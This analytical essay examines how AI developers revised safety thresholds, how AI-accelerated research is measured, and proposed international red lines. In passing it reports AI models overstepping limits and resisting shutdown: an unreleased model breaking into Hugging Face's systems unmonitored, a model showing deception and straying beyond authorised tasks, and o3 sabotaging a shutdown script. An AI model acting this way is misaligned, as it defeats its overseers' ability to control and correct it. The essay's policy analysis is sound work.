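Anthropic made the largest change to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises the original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was still a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

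Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment with two lists. One contains plans the company expects to carry out whatever its rivals do. The other contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, including the strong argument for safety that the old policy had required of Anthropic itself. The company now writes of these recommendations, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

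Anthropic defended the rewrite by arguing that risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) also presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

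Claude Opus 4.6 was near one of the old policy's thresholds when the policy changed. Once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, the old policy required an extra safety case covering the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold two weeks later.

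The evidence behind that determination was thin. Opus 4.6 already scored near the top of most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Eleven thought the model was unlikely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, three thought it likely, and two thought it already could. Anthropic followed up only with the other five, which meant that the follow-up could only lower the number who thought the model could reach the threshold. All five turned out to have had an easier threshold in mind or to be more pessimistic on reflection, and Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the threshold was within reach.

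Deliberate slicing is still a poor description of version 3.0, because a slicer keeps each step too small to notice, and Anthropic announced a complete rewrite and explained why. The company had not simply drifted into the change either. It cited competition and did not claim to have found that the old safeguards were unnecessary. Anthropic had made a promise when it was easy to keep and withdrew it when keeping it might have become hard. In Schelling's terms, the promise was never much of a commitment, because Anthropic's board could change it.

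Some sceptics therefore treat such pledges as statements of what a company expects to want, unless someone could sue or fine it for breaking them. California's SB 53 partly meets this condition by providing for fines, but it lets a developer change its safety plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and handles some of the law's requirements in separate documents.

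Anthropic kept a duty to delay in two cases. If it has, or will imminently have, a model past its threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make that argument and that its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Both duties depend on evidence about rivals' unreleased models, and Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough. The duties are unlikely to apply in a close race, when a pause would put the company at the greatest disadvantage. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's October prospectus confirms that it will not slow frontier AI development on its own.

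Disclosure duties have grown since. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of a report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports, because the August one revealed a good deal that Anthropic did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. One such disclosure, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, was that the filters had been missing for eleven months. This would be normalised deviance if staff knew and had stopped worrying, but an ordinary failure of supervision if nobody had noticed.

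### Persuasion out, manipulation in

OpenAI's first framework scored each model as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas. The company could release a model only if it scored Medium or below with safeguards in place, and develop it further only if it scored High or below. The April 2025 version kept only the High and Critical levels. A model with High capability needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. The test changed from how dangerous the model remained to whether the safeguards were good enough, which leaves more to judgment.

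OpenAI also removed persuasion from the areas it tracks, saying it would deal with the problem through its usage policies and its rules for model behaviour. No model seems to have been close to the limit, since OpenAI had been rating its models medium. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company had also narrowed its requirement to test fine-tuned models (versions trained further for a particular purpose) and had left this out of its own list of changes. A company that changes a rule because it has learned something usually wants to explain why, so unlisted changes deserve more suspicion than announced ones.

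Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The two companies define the problem differently, but they made opposite choices about much the same technology, so it seems unlikely that the evidence determined either choice.

Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research has moved in both directions. In May 2024 its example was a model that could triple the pace of algorithmic progress. In February 2025 the example was AI progress at about twice its 2020–2024 rate, and in September 2025 the company dropped the number and referred only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates. The company said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the most serious threats. Removing the number does not obviously sharpen the definition, but it does let the company avoid disputes over whether a rate just under double meets the threshold.

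A threshold can also slip without any change to its text. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, describes the common practice of comparing a new model with one the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer can skip the more expensive tests. The developer can also pass a model that performs similarly to an earlier one and has similar safeguards. If "similarly" allows a gain of 2 points, and each model becomes the standard for the next, ten releases can add 20 points without any model failing the comparison. NASA's engineers made the same kind of comparison when they judged each damaged seal against the last one that had flown safely. The Forum recommends deeper testing when scores come near a threshold, which guards against this drift as long as somebody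 compares the scores with the original threshold.

### OpenAI stops, then rewrites

In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached its Critical threshold for cyber capability. Under the 2025 framework, that level covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI paused both its work on Astra and its largest training run. On 18 August it announced that it would rewrite the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

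OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules just as a model has reached their top level, as a theory of salami tactics would predict, but it paused training first, and the measures it announced made its own researchers' work harder. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and introduced monitoring that checks every token a model processes. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and increases computing costs by about 20 per cent. OpenAI made it compulsory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as Sol, a cheaper model in the same family as Astra.

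New evidence also showed that OpenAI's framework needed revising, whatever else the company wanted from the revision. An unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and nobody had been monitoring it. Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI then shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine how a model behaves. The *Journal* reported that it showed more deception than before and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The delay was fairly short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, but it shows that OpenAI does not always take the looser reading. The decision is weaker evidence about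 capability thresholds, because GPT-6.1 failed on its behaviour, not its capabilities.

### "Observe or expect"

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research more often than any other.

| In force from | What meets the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Fully automating entry-level AI research work. A higher threshold covers dramatic acceleration |
| February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
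| April 2026 | Doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
| July 2026 | The same doubling, but only if progress is actually speeding up. AI that merely offsets a slowdown does not count |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) described the April change as mostly a clarification, but the two readings it separated differ substantially. Research depends on computing power as well as researchers' work, so making researchers twice as productive does not make models improve twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, estimates that doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers' work by roughly four to nine times.

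Under the July wording, AI can double the rate of progress without meeting the threshold, as long as progress is no faster than it used to be. Suppose models used to improve ninefold a year, but would now improve only threefold without AI's help because researchers have used up the easy ideas. If AI keeps the rate at ninefold, models gain in one year what would otherwise take two (3 × 3 = 9), but they improve no faster than before. Anthropic says it made the change because it wants to detect the start of a runaway process, in which each improvement speeds up the next, and a steady rate is not one. It also says the threshold has proved difficult to put into practice.

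Each rewording after February ruled out a way of meeting the threshold, and each had a respectable argument behind it. The July rewording took effect on July 8, a week before the cut-off date for the August risk report, in which the company had to say whether it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discloses the change near the beginning, along with a revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Still, the company judged its models in August against different thresholds from those it had used in February.

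METR (2026) had already criticized the February report. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but thought the evidence was inadequate to establish this because the staff survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

The public version of the August report put AI's speed-up of Anthropic's research at less than twofold. The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

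METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra, who had not seen the private evidence, thought Anthropic had crossed it by November. METR also concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

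The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the uncertainty in any such estimate is far larger than 0.03, and readers of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to the threshold. Companies can benefit from this kind of precise wording when a threshold is on a continuous scale, because they can report which side of it they are on without saying how close they are.

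*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, in which the company's stated position changed in just over two weeks that autumn. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had occurred in the past, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

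The policy allows this because Anthropic counts the threshold as met when it can "observe or expect" the doubling. Anthropic could easily have defended waiting until it observed the doubling, which would have given it more time, so the declaration is evidence against the view that the company always chooses the convenient reading. A shelved product would be stronger evidence, because Anthropic gave up little by declaring the threshold met. A company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose what it expects, and some investors may welcome news that its research is accelerating. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

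Outsiders cannot check the forecast. The prospectus does not say which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. METR's wider study of the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

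The declaration also leaves Anthropic's obligations unclear. The company's policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic says its rate of progress has crossed the threshold but its newest model has not. On a literal reading, the company can therefore have crossed the threshold without yet needing the review.

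## Can a line be drawn at AI doing AI research?

Anthropic has found it hard to set a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. Governments would find it even harder, because they would have to agree on the threshold with a rival and detect when a foreign company crossed it. Even so, fully automated AI research is the most discussed candidate for a red line between states.

A line at AI doing AI research attracts interest because automated research could speed up its own progress and turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close. The leading state might also lose control of the resulting AI, which would alarm its allies as well as its rivals. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* notes that American and British government institutes already evaluate models for related abilities. The line also sounds like a difference in kind, because people either take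 part in the research or they don't.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

When Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025, they wanted governments to make their threats of sabotage predictable. A government would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step on this escalation ladder gives the rival a chance to stop.

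The strategy does not define exactly which projects would justify sabotage. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, later gave the example on social media of "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". He calls this an intelligence recursion and expects it to take months, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford objects that MAIM lacks the clear red line that nuclear deterrence has. A government knows when someone has attacked it with nuclear weapons.

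In AI Frontiers in September 2025, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that critics were holding MAIM to the wrong standard. They argued that MAIM threatens to disrupt a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as nuclear deterrence does. They see American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme as a closer parallel. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites without ever agreeing on a line with Iran, which supports their argument. But by then Iran had done nearly all the enrichment work for about nine bombs, so the parallel gives less reason to expect that states will act in time.

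### Seven conditions for deterrence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the most systematic criticism of MAIM in April 2025. It took seven conditions for successful deterrence from the general literature and found problems with how MAIM met each of them.

| Condition | MIRI's doubt about MAIM |
|---|---|
| The rival can't take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | Small advances may never clearly cross it |
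| The deterring state can monitor the line | Even developers struggle to predict what their next model will do, and a foreign government sees less |
| It can communicate the line clearly | The strategy leaves the line imprecise |
| It has a credible ability to carry out the threat | Sabotage may only delay a project, because developers can restart from a saved copy of the model |
| It has a credible will to do so | Open attacks could start a wider conflict |
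| The threatened cost exceeds what the rival stands to gain | A delay costs little next to the prospect of dominating the world |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Fear of losing the race may lead leaders to accept extreme risks, though aversion to risk could also restrain them |

MIRI names salami slicing under the first condition and compares the problem to deterrence over Ukraine and Taiwan. It expects the help that the best models give to researchers to "increase smoothly over time". A defender who waits until a rival has thousands of fully autonomous AI researchers would also have little time left to act before the rival could use them to build a decisive weapon.

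An earlier line, at the ability to automate research, would leave more time but brings other difficulties. Developers improve models broadly, so a model built to write better software also becomes better at AI research, even if nobody intends it. Developers can also add abilities after the main training run, through further training or better tools, so a model that passed an inspection may later cross the line.

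MIRI also considers the monitoring plan circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that threats of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. But a state that needs inspections to know whether a rival has crossed the line cannot easily make a credible threat before it has them. MIRI would prefer to draw lines at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which are easier to see. It accepts that these lines would delay some of AI's benefits.

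### Does deterrence need a precise line?

Hendrycks and Khoja say that they do have a line and that it does not need to be precise. They define recursion as "fully autonomous AI research and development", as distinct from the AI-assisted research that companies already do, so steady growth in assistance would not count as recursion. They answer the objection that a recursion could be over in days or weeks by saying that most projections have it taking months to years. If that is still too short, they say, the inspections that MAIM encourages would let states enforce earlier lines.

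IAPS similarly argues that an intelligence explosion that is too fast may catch China unprepared, while one that is too slow may never give the United States a decisive advantage. Between these extremes, China would probably have time to notice the trend and respond. But a process that gradual can also be divided into small steps, and a government with eighteen months to respond would have reason throughout to wait for better evidence.

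Hendrycks and Khoja argue that ambiguity about where a line falls can help a defender. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has blacked out the American power grid. Laws also restrain people while leaving words such as "reasonable" undefined.

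The legal comparison is weak because a court can decide afterwards what was reasonable and enforce its ruling, while two nuclear powers have no such court. The power grid is a better example. Vague threats may have deterred a catastrophic attack, but they have not stopped smaller intrusions. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years.

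The escalation ladder is a better answer to slicing, although Hendrycks and Khoja don't present it as one. In Maass's model, small steps succeed when retaliating would harm the defender more than it would help. A government that could respond only with missiles would let most small steps pass, but one that can corrupt a training run can punish them proportionately. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a rival would learn from early sabotage that it had gone too far. Their argument also doesn't require the threat to stop every project. The threat could still push a rival towards less dangerous methods, or force it to spend money on protection instead of research.

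MIRI agrees that a ladder might make a defender's resolve more credible, but doubts that the lower rungs would achieve enough. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other covertly, but both kept developing AI at a slower pace. Such games are weak evidence, and MIRI says that the sample was small, but they suggest that a rival could come to tolerate minor sabotage as a routine setback.

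### What AI researchers think of the line

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 AI researchers and interviewed 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

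Participants were split over red lines. One, a forecaster, said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that motivates it. A score of 90 per cent on a named test is easy to check, but a company could exceed that score harmlessly or do something dangerous without reaching it. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better but would be hard for inspectors to measure.

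Others worried that a line might come too early and block useful work, or too late to be useful. A researcher at a leading company thought that a near-term threshold might turn out to be "not that big of a deal" once companies reached it. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is close to Schelling's reason for liking simple rules. Five participants clearly preferred transparency, such as compulsory reporting on how far companies have automated their research. Such reporting would help outsiders see automation gradually increase, but wouldn't settle when anyone should act.

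In the interviews, seventeen participants described a similar, gradual path to automation, which Field and colleagues divide into stages. AI first speeds up researchers, then takes over parts of projects while people set the direction, and finally runs whole cycles of research. One participant objected to the "all or nothing" view that self-improvement doesn't happen today and will suddenly start one day.

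The sample is small and not random. Ten participants came through personal contacts and referrals, and the 157 people who did not take part may hold different views. A single researcher identified the themes, and Anthropic's Claude sorted the answers into categories for the charts. The interviews took place just before the period in which METR measured a marked acceleration.

### Twice as fast with people still in charge

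METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Their main public measurement compares how fast scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024.

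Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made as much progress in a year as it would have made in about 23 months at the old pace. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests the estimate may have fallen because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, and its conclusion covers only well-specified tasks.

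METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted the reasons for that guess, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment.

The same investigation found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers reported "signs of life". Recursion had therefore not begun by Hendrycks's definition. Yet in a year, Anthropic would have gained almost eleven months on a rival that stayed at the old pace. This evidence seems to support MIRI's warning about slicing, since a government waiting for full automation would have had nothing to respond to. METR had made a related criticism, that Anthropic's February risk report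 overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

Whether the change looks like a slope or a jump depends partly on which models an observer can see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at public models can describe the record as a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, with an otherwise unchanged pace. Including internal models shows that the pace itself is rising. A foreign government without access to those models could easily mistake the rising pace for a single jump.

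Cotra calculates that researchers must now work perhaps ten times faster to double overall progress. This is more than her estimate for the start of the acceleration, because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. She stresses that the figure is very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. In 2025 one of Field and colleagues' participants had proposed a tenfold gain as a milestone for automated research. If Cotra is right, Anthropic has reached that milestone while people still run the research, and no single event marked when it did.

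### From 27 hours to 40

METR's other main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. A standard way to fit the results is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is its time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Nothing abrupt happens there. If β is 0.8, for example, a model with a 27-hour horizon completes about 58 per cent of 18-hour tasks and 42 per cent of 40-hour tasks.

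*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the best public models had reached horizons of about 27 hours by November 2026, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. At that pace, a company that released a model every two months would lengthen the horizon by nearly half each time, so its next release would go from 27 hours to about 40. One participant in the interview study had called 40 hours an important benchmark. A government that drew its line there would have to explain why 40 hours is intolerable when it had accepted 27 two months earlier.

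The same multiple on this scale can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A treaty that allowed one doubling a year would permit more real progress in some years than in others.

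Progress is also less impressive on work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer, and a computer can't readily check whether a research direction is worth pursuing. If AI acquires this kind of judgment last, that might be a clear enough change to draw a red line there. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

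In everyday work the horizon may be far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from models' scores on a capability index, which adds uncertainty. Still, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's doubling rate. Two governments that agreed on a limit in hours but measured it with different tasks could disagree by that long about when a company reached it.

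### Is removing the last person a break?

The best argument that full automation is a real break is that human time would no longer limit research. One of Field and colleagues' participants called human time "one massive binding constraint" that would disappear once models could judge their own work. As long as research needs people, they limit its speed, however fast the AI works. Without them, a company can expand its research by adding chips.

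A simple calculation shows when this matters. Suppose that AI takes over a share a of the work in a research project and does that share k times as fast as people, who still do the rest at their old speed. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a / k)

| Share of the work done by AI | Speed-up if AI is 20 times as fast as people | Speed-up if AI is 1,000 times as fast |
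|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 91 |
| 100% | 20 | 1,000 |

If AI is 20 times as fast as people, removing them from the last 1 per cent of the work speeds up research by only a fifth, which makes it another small step. If AI is 1,000 times as fast, the same step makes research eleven times faster. Removing people therefore makes a large difference only once AI does its share of the work extremely quickly, and by then a company has a strong reason to cross the line. One professor in the interview study predicted that when people become the bottleneck, companies "will try to remove the humans, by all means".

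The need for experiments would make the break less sharp. In Cotra's simple model, researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of the work. The elevenfold jump would then make discovery about 3.3 times as fast. That is still a large change, whereas the first column's last step would add less than 10 per cent.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects full automation sooner but thinks it is far from inevitable that this would cause an intelligence explosion. That depends on whether better AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Anthropic's results count against the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large speed-up, but Davidson thinks computing power could still become a constraint later.

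The point at which the process starts to sustain itself would mark a difference in kind, but it could be almost impossible to see. Suppose that AI's capability takes six months to double. If each later doubling takes 5 per cent less time than the one before, the process keeps accelerating. If each takes 5 per cent more, it gradually slows. The first three doublings would take 17.1 months on the accelerating path and 18.9 months on the slowing one. METR could not narrow its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration beyond a range of 1.3 to 3, so nobody could reliably tell these paths apart that early.

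The last human approval, without which a system can't start training its successor, looks more promising as a line. It concerns authority, which a system either has or lacks, so it allows the kind of yes-or-no rule that Schelling favoured. Someone at the company has to grant a system the power to proceed without permission, and inspectors with access could look for a record of that decision.

However, people may approve many separate steps: the choice of experiment, the computing budget, changes to the code, the start of a training run and the use of the new model inside the company. If managers drop these approvals one at a time, some human approval remains until the end, and the last one dropped may be the least important.

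They can also keep every approval but make the reviews meaningless. Suppose AI researchers propose 1,000 changes a day and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, which takes about 21 people working eight hours a day. If the number of changes rises to 10,000 and the company hires nobody, each change gets one minute, and at 100,000 it gets six seconds, though a person still approves every one. A rule could require at least ten minutes for each change, but that would put the line back on a continuous scale, where the company could argue that nine minutes is enough.

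Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a human is approving the AI's work, because a data centre uses much the same chips and electricity either way. A foreign government would need inspectors or spies inside the company to find out. Hendrycks and Khoja's case for a line here therefore depends heavily on the inspections they hope deterrence will produce.

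## Which AI red lines mark a difference of kind?

Several other proposed red lines, such as bans on AI systems that launch nuclear weapons, copy themselves or refuse to shut down, sound as definite as the last human approval in AI research. A strong line passes the five tests drawn from nuclear limits and land grabs: it is a matter of yes or no, visible to outsiders, hard to approach gradually, hard to cross by accident, and backed by parties who recognise it and will respond.

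None of the eight candidate red lines passes all five tests. Lines about what people do or authorise generally do better than lines about what a model can do.

### What the campaigns ask for

In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposed five red lines in Beijing. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
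- "unduly" increase its own power and influence
- "substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause "serious" financial losses
- be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

Only the first red line avoids a word of degree. The scientists had good reason to include such words in the others, since a model that teaches chemistry helps a would-be weapon designer a little, and few people want to ban it. But developers can dispute how each word applies. The same statement asked governments to register models above certain levels of compute or capability, so even a campaign for absolute limits needed a numerical threshold.

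The Global Call for AI Red Lines leaves governments to choose the lines but offers examples, including AI authority over nuclear launches, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, AI that can replicate itself without authorisation, and systems that people cannot immediately switch off after losing control of them. The campaign also proposes that independent testers examine models before release and that an international body audit compliance.

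*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces AI red lines to the prohibitions on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines, which treat some risks as intolerable instead of trying to manage them. The 1997 mine treaty shows how a definition can help. It bans any mine designed to explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact, whatever its size or power, so better explosives don't bring an army any closer to the line. The definition still left a dispute over anti-vehicle mines sensitive enough for a person to set off. A good definition also can't stop a government from leaving the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia.

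### Eight candidates

In the table, a strong line would have "yes" in the first, second and last columns and "no" in the other two.

| Candidate | Yes or no? | Can outsiders see a crossing? | Can someone approach it by degrees? | Can someone cross it by accident? | Do the parties recognise it, and will someone respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear launch | Yes | No | Yes, through warnings and advice | Unlikely | The US and China recognise it, but have named no response |
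| Publishing model weights | Yes | Yes, at once | Yes, if the ban covers only dangerous models | Yes, through a leak | No shared rule |
| Self-replication | Only with an agreed definition | Rarely | Yes | Possibly | Many name it, but nobody has promised a response |
| An agent leaving its test environment | Yes, if the test has a clear boundary | Sometimes | To some extent | Yes | Officials have responded, without a specific rule |
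| Refusal of shutdown | In a single case, but not across many | Rarely | Yes, through delay | Yes | Many name it, but nobody has promised a response |
| Uses banned by the EU AI Act | Mostly | Sometimes | Yes, through the exceptions | Sometimes | Yes, with large fines |
| Autonomous weapons without human control | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes | States disagree on the definition |
| Expert-level help with biological weapons | No | Only through tests | Yes | Yes | Companies set their own versions |

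The red line with the strongest recognition is human control over the use of nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, after President Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima, both governments said that people should keep control of the decision to use them. The two statements are not a treaty and include no way to check compliance, and a foreign government can't inspect the software in a rival's command system.

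A state could also keep its promise while giving AI more and more influence over the decision. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger. If an AI system had combined the sensor readings, ranked the possible responses and recommended one, a person would still have made the decision, but with less chance of spotting the mistake. Even so, the formal line may well hold, because leaders have little to gain from giving up their authority to launch. The ceiling on nuclear tests probably held for a similar reason.

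Publication of model weights is the easiest crossing to see, because it is done in public. A ban on publishing any weights would be clear, but it would also block the release of thousands of harmless models. A ban limited to dangerous models would again be open to erosion in small steps, because a developer could point out that its new model is only slightly more capable than one already on the internet. Someone other than the developer can also cross this line. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

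For autonomous weapons, "human control" could mean that a person picks every target, approves the machine's choices, watches with the power to veto them, or only sets the area and hours in which the weapon may fire. An army can move from the first arrangement to the last in small steps. Many warships already carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, and few governments want to give those up. The International Committee of the Red Cross has suggested a sharper rule, which would ban autonomous weapons designed to target people. This would distinguish guns that shoot down missiles from guns that target soldiers, but it would still leave disputes about attacks on vehicles with people inside.

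What counts as "expert-level" help with biological weapons depends on the expert and the task. In April 2025 the paper "Virology Capabilities Test" reported that OpenAI's o3 answered 44 per cent of its questions about laboratory problems correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions chosen to match their specialities. A public model had outscored the experts, yet nobody treated the result as crossing an agreed red line. There was some reason for this, since answering written questions is different from guiding a novice through months of practical work. But a developer can make the same objection to almost any test that is safe to run.

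### How often may a model refuse to shut down?

A model's tendency to refuse shutdown is a matter of degree, even though each test run has a yes-or-no result. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down partway through. Even when told to allow the shutdown, o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs. A developer could reduce that rate to 3% or 1% and present the reduction as progress.

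A limit of zero would be clearer, but no test can show that a model meets it. If a model refuses with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no refusals in n independent trials is

(1 − p)^n

If a model never refuses a shutdown command in n trials, and n is large, the test rules out with 95 per cent confidence only refusal rates above about 3/n. For a thousand trials, that is 0.3 per cent. A model with that refusal rate would refuse about 3,000 of every million shutdown commands it received. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in use as it did in the test, which may be false if it can tell the difference. The same problem affects any ban on model behaviour, including bans on self-replication and escape.

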